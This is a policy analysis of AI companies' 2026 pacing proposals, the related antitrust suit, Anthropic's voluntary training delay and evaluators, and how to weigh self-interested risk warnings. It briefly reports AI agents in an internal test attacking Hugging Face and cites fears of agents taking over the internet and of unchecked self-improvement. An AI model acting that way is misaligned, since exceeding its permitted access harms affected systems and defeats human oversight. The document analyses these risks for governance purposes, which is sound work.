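On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI, now named in court papers as SpaceXAI. They claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint contains no leaked emails. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the consumers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

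The consumers do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they don't need to, because a sincere agreement can also break the law. Their difficulty is that companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI, and praising a rival's essay falls well short of making a contract.

Some cooperation may be possible without a new antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing rules leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hammond would use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them some protection from antitrust claims. Officials would then be present while competitors discussed how fast to develop AI.

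Opponents see the request as an attempt to gain market power. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Amodei described a considerably narrower waiver for safety talks.

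Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on which developers it covers. If only the leading American companies slowed down, others could compete with them more easily, as they could under a testing rule that applied only to the best models. If the government limited all developers to the same rate of improvement, the leading company would keep its lead. A rule that stopped any model above a certain level of capability until its safeguards improved would delay the leader first.

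### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on AI, which he now wanted people to call "Super Intelligence". He described the accord as "morally binding", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the six companies voluntarily accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight.

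The accord does not slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote more positively that it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The accord's importance may depend on whether its commitments gain legal force, which would make them government intervention. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House was considering this.

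China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering" and said the country had no plans to slow down. Yet White also reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. During a Chinese state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed on a modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up. A hotline would help each side tell an accident from an attack but would not limit the AI systems either side trains.

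### The November principles

By the time Amodei published his second essay, on 30 November, Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress from January. He now set out what a law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
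2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company might, for example, have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people.
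5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use is the largest change from the June proposal, which concerned release. The change follows from the events of the summer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. Amodei also wants companies to share sensitive information with evaluators or regulators, who might otherwise know nothing about a model that a company never sells.

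He would pace development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This version would constrain the leader first, so it fits poorly with the claim that he wants to freeze the current ranking. But he has not said where the thresholds would lie or who would measure safety, and nobody has a scale for comparing gains in capability with gains in alignment.

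He also wrote that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points.

The usual objection is that China would overtake a country that slows down. Stanton quotes Amodei's answer, which combines domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, no remote Chinese access to data centres, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the extra year or two he wants could use up the whole lead unless these measures hold China back.

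### What Anthropic changed by itself

Amodei presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards voluntarily following these principles. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists most of the measures. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage of training a model.

| Measure | Position on 30 November | What would end or change it |
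|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A standing commitment, in effect since October | No end date, but Anthropic could withdraw the access |
| Later pretraining of the next model | Moved from November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on security and alignment |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | In effect, and some launches have slipped | Better classifiers against misuse |
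| Staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens in recent months and more than 100 now | A decision to move them back |
| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | An experiment | Amodei says that it may grow longer |

No law requires any of this. Anthropic could make some of it more binding without waiting for Congress, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company wrote the 14-day wait into its framework, the state could penalise it for ignoring it. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but only in public. Amodei wrote only that he hopes to formalise the steps over time.

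Anthropic's record is a reason not to rely on its promises alone. The 2023 promise that Sanders quoted was the centrepiece of its safety policy, but the company dropped it in February 2026, *Time* reported. Anthropic said it would delay development only if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors went ahead. The November delay is consistent with this weaker policy, since by then Anthropic arguably did lead. But the company made its new promise to slow down only a few days ago, and could withdraw it as it did the earlier one.

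The use of evaluators is the most developed of the measures. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had employee-like access. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had doubted in September that such an arrangement could work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also argued that evaluators who are paid far less than the company's employees will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

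METR has since published at least one finding that is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking everyone to slow down. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably much of the reason. But the finding may have appealed to investors, so publishing it was a weak test of METR's independence. Publishing evidence that Anthropic had broken a safety promise would be a much stronger test.

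White also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI Security Institute, but she does not say why. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic had not ended the cooperation. Still, a company that chooses who tests which model keeps considerable control over the testing.

Two weeks is a short wait when a company takes months to build a new model. If the cycle takes 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 16 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it. However fast the research became, Anthropic could use at most about 26 successive models a year to build better ones. The rule therefore slows development only slightly now, but would slow it much more in the runaway case that Amodei fears. However, older models can continue doing research during the wait, and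 Anthropic decides which new models "advance the frontier" and therefore have to wait.

### What slowing down is worth to Anthropic

Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for slower development. It had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would help the company and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

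Anthropic went ahead with its share sale on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. By the end of the first day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic will presumably spend much of the money on computing power, which makes models more capable. It could also spend some on safety, but raising $81 billion seems inconsistent with slowing down. The sale also brought in shareholders who expect growth and may object to the next delay.

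Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a financial motive that has little to do with holding back rivals. If every company spent less on its next model, each could earn more from its current one. Spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may also not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic would benefit most from a slowdown, since it had the best model to sell.

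In *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, Weinberg notes that Amodei tends to publish his most important messages as essays on his own website, where nobody interrupts to ask how much a proposal would benefit his company.

Commercial motives would explain the September essay better than they would explain the November delay. An industry-wide slowdown protects the leading company's position, but the leader gives up part of its lead if it slows down alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. And if METR is right that Anthropic now works twice as fast, the company lost about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks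 a year ago.

The real cost may be lower. Anthropic can use the computers to serve customers or improve existing models in the meantime. It had also released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, and a company with the top-ranked model on sale loses less by waiting than one that is behind. Outsiders can't tell whether training would otherwise have started in November, since large projects often run late for ordinary reasons. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. The METR staff inside the company could check this, and if they confirmed it, the delay would be a better costly signal than anything in the essay.

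Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, adding more than $250 billion to the company's value. The rise fits the suspicion that the announcement was a marketing exercise, but one day's price is weak evidence for it. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen below $83 and recovered. Only about 5 percent of the company was sold to the public, and when few shares are available, a modest amount of buying can move the price a long way. The essay contained several pieces of news besides the delay, and investors received other news the same day.

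Even if the delay caused the rise, the price would show what investors thought of the delay, not why Amodei ordered it, and a fall of 15.9 percent would not have proved him sincere either. Investors may have decided that a careful company is less likely to suffer a ruinous accident, or that regulation was coming and Anthropic was better prepared for it.

### Those who want more than pacing

Yoshua Bengio had called the summer's incidents a "wake-up call". On 8 October he published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The advice attacks the core of Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, which he says works largely through recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If people who care about safety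 stopped applying to these companies, this pressure on them would disappear.

Bengio's advice would also have drawbacks. The researchers who stayed would be the ones who worry least, and somebody has to do the safety work on models that the companies will build anyway. But a company that can't hire enough good researchers will have to slow down.

Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top has some good effects but calls Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". By Amodei's account, the strategy works best for the company in the lead, so Anthropic has a reason to stay in the lead, which speeds up the other companies. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rival companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

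Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that a company would be worse off if it alone stopped development. That assumption treats the laboratories as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Irving thinks the danger has become so great that this no longer describes them, and that if one stopped, the others would find it easier to follow. When Mowshowitz quoted this in the summer, he was not yet persuaded, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

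Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion. The company has withdrawn its 2023 promise, so outsiders have no published test to hold it to.

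### The British proposal

On the day Amodei published his second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

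The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to attempt what Amodei calls global coordination. But because it works by consensus, either country could reduce the compact to general principles, as large military powers did in the talks on autonomous weapons. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so binding rules in Britain may have to wait for an agreement that depends on other governments.

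### Whether anyone else slowed down

OpenAI slowed development for a time, and Mowshowitz wrote in August that it was doing so deliberately after the Hugging Face attack. But the company also had its own failure to fix. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second only to Fable 5.2. Altman has kept his promise about evaluators more clearly than his promise about pace. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

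Google and xAI show no sign of having slowed. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, as Constantin noted. On 10 November Musk, who had agreed with Amodei, predicted that his next model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK.

By early December Anthropic was the only frontier company known to have delayed training a model to slow the pace of development, and it had done so 11 weeks after asking everyone else to slow down. Stanton reports that Amodei thinks voluntary restraint is not enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger everyone, however carefully the others behave. His competitors' behaviour supports this argument, and with it the second condition for intervention. It also weakens the antitrust case, because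 subscribers can't have lost much from a joint slowdown that most of the defendants do not seem to have joined.

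## How much weight an interested warning deserves

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic delayed its next model in November out of fear, for commercial advantage, or both. Legislators still have to vote on AI bills. They can use a warning without knowing its motive by asking how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger.

### What a motive changes

A fire-alarm salesman who says that a house is burning may be right, and his commission has no effect on whether it is. But the commission gives him some reason to say so whether or not he sees smoke, so a listener learns less from his warning.

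A speaker's interests matter only for the parts of a warning that a listener must take on trust. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone who fully knows the arguments for a claim learns very little more from knowing who made them. Anyone can follow Amodei's reasoning that a company saves money by switching off its bioweapons classifiers, and it would be just as good if Huang had written it. But when Amodei wrote that Anthropic's models might double or triple a user's chances of success, he relied on the company's own measurements, so his interests matter.

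In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts without knowing their subject. Interests and biases are only one of the five kinds of evidence he lists. The others are the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as formal credentials, and the experts' past record. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

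The people with firsthand knowledge of an AI system usually own shares in the company that makes it. Anthropic's staff know the most about Claude and gain the most if it sells. Hinton gains little from his warnings, but he has not worked inside a frontier AI company since 2023.

### A warning in numbers

Suppose a legislator thinks, before hearing from anyone, that there is a 10 percent chance that a certain AI risk is serious. An AI company would warn about the risk with a probability of 0.9 if it is serious and 0.6 if it is not, since a warning also brings publicity. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

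Of 1,000 such risks, 100 would be serious. The company would warn about 90 of those and 540 of the other 900, so 90 of its 630 warnings, or about 14 percent, would be right. A warning from the company should therefore raise the legislator's estimate of the chance that a risk is serious from 10 to about 14 percent.

An expert with nothing to sell also warns about 90 percent of the serious risks, but about only 20 percent of the others. That makes 90 correct warnings and 180 false alarms, so the expert's warning raises the estimate to about 33 percent. The company is just as good at noticing danger, and its warning raises the estimate less only because it gives more false alarms.

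A warning from a company that warns about everything is no reason to raise or lower a 10 percent estimate of the danger. So people are mistaken when they conclude that a danger must be fake because somebody profits from talking about it.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a chip maker has an 80 percent chance of denying the risk if it is serious and a 95 percent chance if it is not. Its denial would lower a listener's estimate of the probability that the risk is serious from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. On these numbers, Huang's assurance that the risk is zero should change a listener's mind very little.

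Nobody has measured how often AI companies raise false alarms, partly because few of their warnings come with dates, so it makes sense to try several values. If the company's false-alarm probability were 0.4, its warning would raise the estimate to 20 percent, and if it were 0.8, to only 11 percent.

### Several warnings from one circle

If a second expert, equally reliable and fully independent, gives the same warning, the estimate rises from 33 to about 69 percent. If the second expert signs whatever the first one signs, the estimate stays at 33 percent. If the second copies the first half the time and otherwise thinks independently, the estimate rises to about 44 percent, so even partial copying makes the second expert's warning nearly as weak as the company's.

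Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and 1,324 employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. Many of them had worked together and read the same papers, and could see who else was signing. Amodei, for example, worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be, though stronger than a single investigation.

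Philosophers disagree about how much less evidence people add when their opinions are not independent. Goldman argued against judging a view by how many people hold it, because people who merely follow another believer add no evidence. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that followers sometimes do add evidence, since a follower might be a good judge of whom to follow, and he gave a qualified defence of considering how many people agree. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, showed that even someone willing to defer to either of two experts cannot combine their opinions without a view of how the experts are related.

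People close to those issuing the warnings can still disagree with them. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and came to the opposite conclusion about extinction. Agreement between people with opposed interests deserves even more weight. OpenAI and Google defended open-weight models in July but share Anthropic's concern about biological risks.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it, the message doesn't commit the speaker to anything, and no one can check it. Most speeches and essays about AI risk come close to this.

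*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker and a listener who want somewhat different things. In the model, the speaker reveals the truth only roughly, in effect by saying which of several ranges it falls into. Under further assumptions, the listener benefits more from the exchange when their interests are more alike.

Suppose the size of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The listener wants a response as strong as the danger, while the speaker wants one 10 points stronger. If the speaker added 10 to each figure, the listener would learn to subtract 10, the speaker would start adding 20, and exact figures would soon become useless.

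The speaker could still communicate honestly with two words, "low" and "high". "Low" would mean a danger below 30, and the listener would respond with 15, the middle of that range. "High" would mean a danger above 30, and the listener would respond with 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the speaker wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The speaker does better by saying "low" below that point and "high" above it, so has no reason to lie. If the speaker wanted a response only 2 points stronger, they could use up to five grades of danger. If the gap were 25 points or more, the listener would learn nothing.

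The executives' warnings use vague words such as "substantial" and "could" instead of probabilities. But honest scientists also do this when they are unsure, so vagueness alone does not prove bias.

A speaker may be more honest in repeated dealings in order to build credibility. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of how AI agents report their own confidence, cites a 1985 paper by Sobel for this result. AI executives return to Congress, but a forecast about unemployment in 2030 cannot affect their credibility until the bills it was meant to influence have passed or failed.

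### What makes a sacrifice convincing

The size of a sacrifice alone proves little. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why with an employer who cannot tell able applicants, who would produce 2 units, from less able ones, who would produce 1. Education adds nothing to either group's output, but able people need half as much money and effort to get it.

The employer pays 2 units to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. If the required education costs a less able person 1.5 units, that person won't get it, because the extra pay is only 1. The same education costs an able person 0.75, so that person gains by getting it. The employer can then identify able workers perfectly by their diplomas. If the education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

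A training delay works the same way. Suppose it costs any AI company $2 billion and earns praise worth $1 billion from customers, recruits and officials. A cynical company would lose $1 billion by delaying, so it carries on. A company that believes in the danger also values the added safety at $1.5 billion, which brings its benefits to $2.5 billion, so it delays. If the praise were worth $3 billion, both companies would delay, and nobody could tell from the delay which one believed in the danger.

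This is why it matters what a company expected when it acted. If Anthropic foresaw the November rise in its share price, a cynical company would also have ordered the delay. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence of sincerity, because the company could not have counted on public sympathy.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 brief and applied them to AI. A speaker can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also incur a sunk cost at the start, instalment costs later, or a reducible cost that it may recover over time.

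Anthropic has tried all four. Its 2023 promise to pause tied its hands, but it dropped the promise and still had a record share sale, so the penalty for breaking its word can't have been heavy. It gave up immediate sales when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, yet it still published a 244-page safety report on the model, as the University of Maryland paper *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Its classifiers are an instalment cost, because it pays to run them every time somebody uses Claude. Much of its other safety research is a reducible cost, because business customers will pay for a more reliable model.

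Past restraint may also be a poor guide to later conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its word. Even a state that meant its promise might later have different leaders or aims. Both problems apply to a company that investors now value at more than a trillion dollars and whose new shareholders never agreed to its founders' promises.

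### When to act

A government should consider a measure if:

probability × harm × share of the harm prevented > cost

The share should include only harm that companies would not have prevented by themselves. The rule then covers all four conditions for intervention.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a testing law costing $5 billion would prevent a fifth of the expected harm. At the legislator's original estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the law is worth $20 billion. After the company's warning it is worth about $29 billion, and after the independent expert's, about $67 billion. The law is worth more than it costs in all three cases, and would be at any probability above 2.5 percent, so the decision to act does not depend on whether the company is sincere.

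Motive matters more when the harm is smaller. Suppose the harm is $20 billion and a measure costing $1 billion would prevent a quarter of it. The measure's expected benefit is about $0.7 billion after the company's warning and $1.7 billion after the expert's, so the government should act on the expert's warning but not on the company's.

When the potential harm is very large, an interested adviser can do the most damage by influencing which measure the government chooses. Suppose the company truthfully says that the trillion-dollar danger is serious, but recommends a disclosure rule that costs $1 billion and prevents only 1 percent of the harm. At a 14 percent probability of harm, the rule is worth $1.4 billion, so it passes the test with a net benefit of $0.4 billion. The testing law's net benefit is almost $24 billion, so the public loses about $23 billion if the government chooses the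 disclosure rule instead. Governments therefore need to compare measures with each other as well as with doing nothing.

Anthropic's June framework and its weaker October draft differed in this way, since both responded to the same dangers.

A weak measure can even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which one company builds a general AI system, another adapts it for a particular use, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. Under some conditions, a weak minimum backfires. This could happen if the first company does less safety work because it expects the second to make up the difference. The share of harm prevented in the rule above would be negative in that case.

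### Two objections to the rule

Precaution can seem to justify anything. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, human extinction would be a loss of $8 quadrillion, and removing even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $8 billion. Anyone who wanted a law could use this reasoning to justify it by describing a terrible enough outcome.

But an opponent could do the same, for example by claiming a one-in-a-million chance that the law would let a dictatorship dominate the world. The two stories cancel out, which is a good reason to ignore tiny probabilities supported only by a story and to demand evidence that the proposed measure would work. The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and controlled trials can test some of the steps an attacker would need.

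The other objection is that rules carry risks too, which a government will underestimate if it counts only the expense of compliance. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. They could also divert money and attention from repairing the systems that attackers exploit. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as volatile and argues that it undermines safety and governance worldwide.

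Some rules also discourage warnings. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable in June, a commenter on the LessWrong post *american government takes down claude fable* pointed out that other companies now had a reason to understate what their models could do, or to test them less. Companies that test less may miss dangers they could otherwise have reported.

Under the rule, these risks count against a particular measure and may be enough to reject it, but they do not show that doing nothing is safe. The voluntary order of 2 June avoided most of these risks. However, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes an article in which Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat objected that the order "stopped at the trailhead" because it bound nobody.

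### The cases compared

| Forecast or warning | Speaker's gain | Speaker's sacrifice | Independent evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future models need a licence because they could do grave harm (Altman, 2023) | Trust, and perhaps an entry barrier | Little, since licences would have applied to later models | Hinton and Bengio shared the fear, but there was little test data | Reporting duties by executive order, revoked in 2025 |
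| AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent by 2030 (Amodei, 2025) | Advertising for Claude | Little; he suggested a tax on AI revenue, but Anthropic later named no rate | A 19 percent employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs, but unemployment of 4.0 percent | A tracker in California, no federal law |
| AI could let many more people carry out a biological attack by mid-2026 (Amodei, 2023) | Testing rules that burden open-weight rivals most | Classifiers that add close to 5 percent to the cost of running some models | No significant benefit to novices on the core tasks of a 2025 laboratory trial | State transparency laws, no mandatory tests |
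| Claude is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic, 2026) | Public sympathy, help with recruiting | An agreement worth up to $200 million, with far more revenue at risk | Little public test data, though two appeals judges also doubted its predictability | Penalties against Anthropic, one still in force |
| Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, 2026) | Publicity for the model | Sales lost by holding it back | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer | A voluntary review, then the removal of two newer models for 18 days |
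| Misbehaving agents could take over the internet by September 2027 (Amodei, 2026) | More time to profit from the best model on sale | A delay of at least six weeks in training the next one | The Hugging Face attack, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up | A voluntary accord with no limit on pace |

Amodei or his company gave five of these six warnings, and they do not all deserve the same weight. His jobs forecast also advertises Claude, whereas Anthropic turned away a powerful customer with its warning about weapons. A listener might put the probability of a false alarm near the company's 0.6 in the example for the jobs forecast, and closer to the expert's 0.2 for the weapons warning.

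The government's response had little to do with how much a speaker sacrificed. The government acted fastest on cyberattacks, where there was already evidence of what a model could do, and it punished Anthropic when the company risked the most.

Incentives also affect which dangers companies mention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the 2022–2025 technical documents of seven leading AI model families for terms related to different risks. The developers had long considered hate speech, harmful content and malicious use, and had recently focused more on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They gave much less attention to addiction and to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work. Academic researchers had similar priorities. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats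 to users' thinking or mental health.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, including regulation, commercial incentives and the difficulty of detecting such harms early. They say this list is based largely on their own perception, and a keyword search cannot show how seriously a company takes a problem. Still, the commercial explanation is plausible. A company can block questions about pathogens without losing many customers, but the obvious remedy for addiction is for people to use the product less. A company would probably keep quiet about addiction whether or not it was serious, so its silence is no reason to think the problem is minor.

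### What businesses tell regulators

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they finalize it. Some scholars fear that companies can get their way by overwhelming officials with technical material, which is called information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, November 2026). They left out duplicates and very short comments, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

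Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations may divide the work.

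More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, and businesses did not differ reliably from the rest. But 38 commenters made 55 percent of these citations: thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities.

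Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. This is only partly reassuring, because they did not examine what the cited websites contained. AI developers often publish their safety reports and test results on their own websites, so the website citations could include the evidence that regulators find hardest to check. The study's "business" group also covers every kind of firm that commented, and frontier AI companies are a tiny part of it. Finally, Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the citations influenced any rule.

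Earlier research found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. If businesses supply less evidence and still have more influence, much of that influence probably comes through other channels, such as lobbying, testimony or private meetings. Amazon's report on Fable, for example, reached officials without going through public comments.

### Safeguards against interested advice

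Independent testing reduces false alarms. If officials waited for outside testers to reproduce a company's result before relying on it, and this cut the probability of a false alarm from 0.6 to 0.2, the company's warning would deserve as much weight as the expert's. Having a public agency assign the testers, as Anthropic suggested in June, helps keep them independent in practice. When a company pays for a study, advance registration and blind grading can protect the result from bias, as they did in the Boston laboratory trial.

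Disclosing a speaker's interests is easy, but less useful than checking the speaker's claims. Listeners learn which speakers to discount, but not by how much. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and listeners did not discount their advice enough to make up for it. Witnesses before Congress should still have to declare shares, contracts and funding, but someone also has to check what they say.

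Compulsory access to data would give officials evidence that companies keep to themselves. The law has to require companies to run tests as well as report the results. In theory, if companies can prove their results, the one with the best results will publish them voluntarily, and officials can then suspect the worst of any that stay silent. If a company can avoid running the test, however, officials can't tell whether its silence hides a bad result. For employment, the useful data include AI companies' records of how customers use their models and employers' records of the jobs they did not refill. For biological weapons, they include records of attempted misuse, which the public now knows about mainly from cases that Anthropic selected.

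Companies also need some protection when they report bad news. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty, and the reports help prevent accidents. A similar rule for AI could spare a company punishment for discovering a dangerous ability in its model, while still letting the government restrict the model and penalise anyone who hid such a finding.

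Finally, officials can use a company's evidence about a danger without following its advice on the remedy. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a national security think tank, explains that commercial incentives will probably have a large effect on how AI develops. Those incentives can also affect policy advice. An agency could ask every company that recommends a measure to name the measure it would least like to face, then pay independent analysts to estimate how much harm each measure would prevent.
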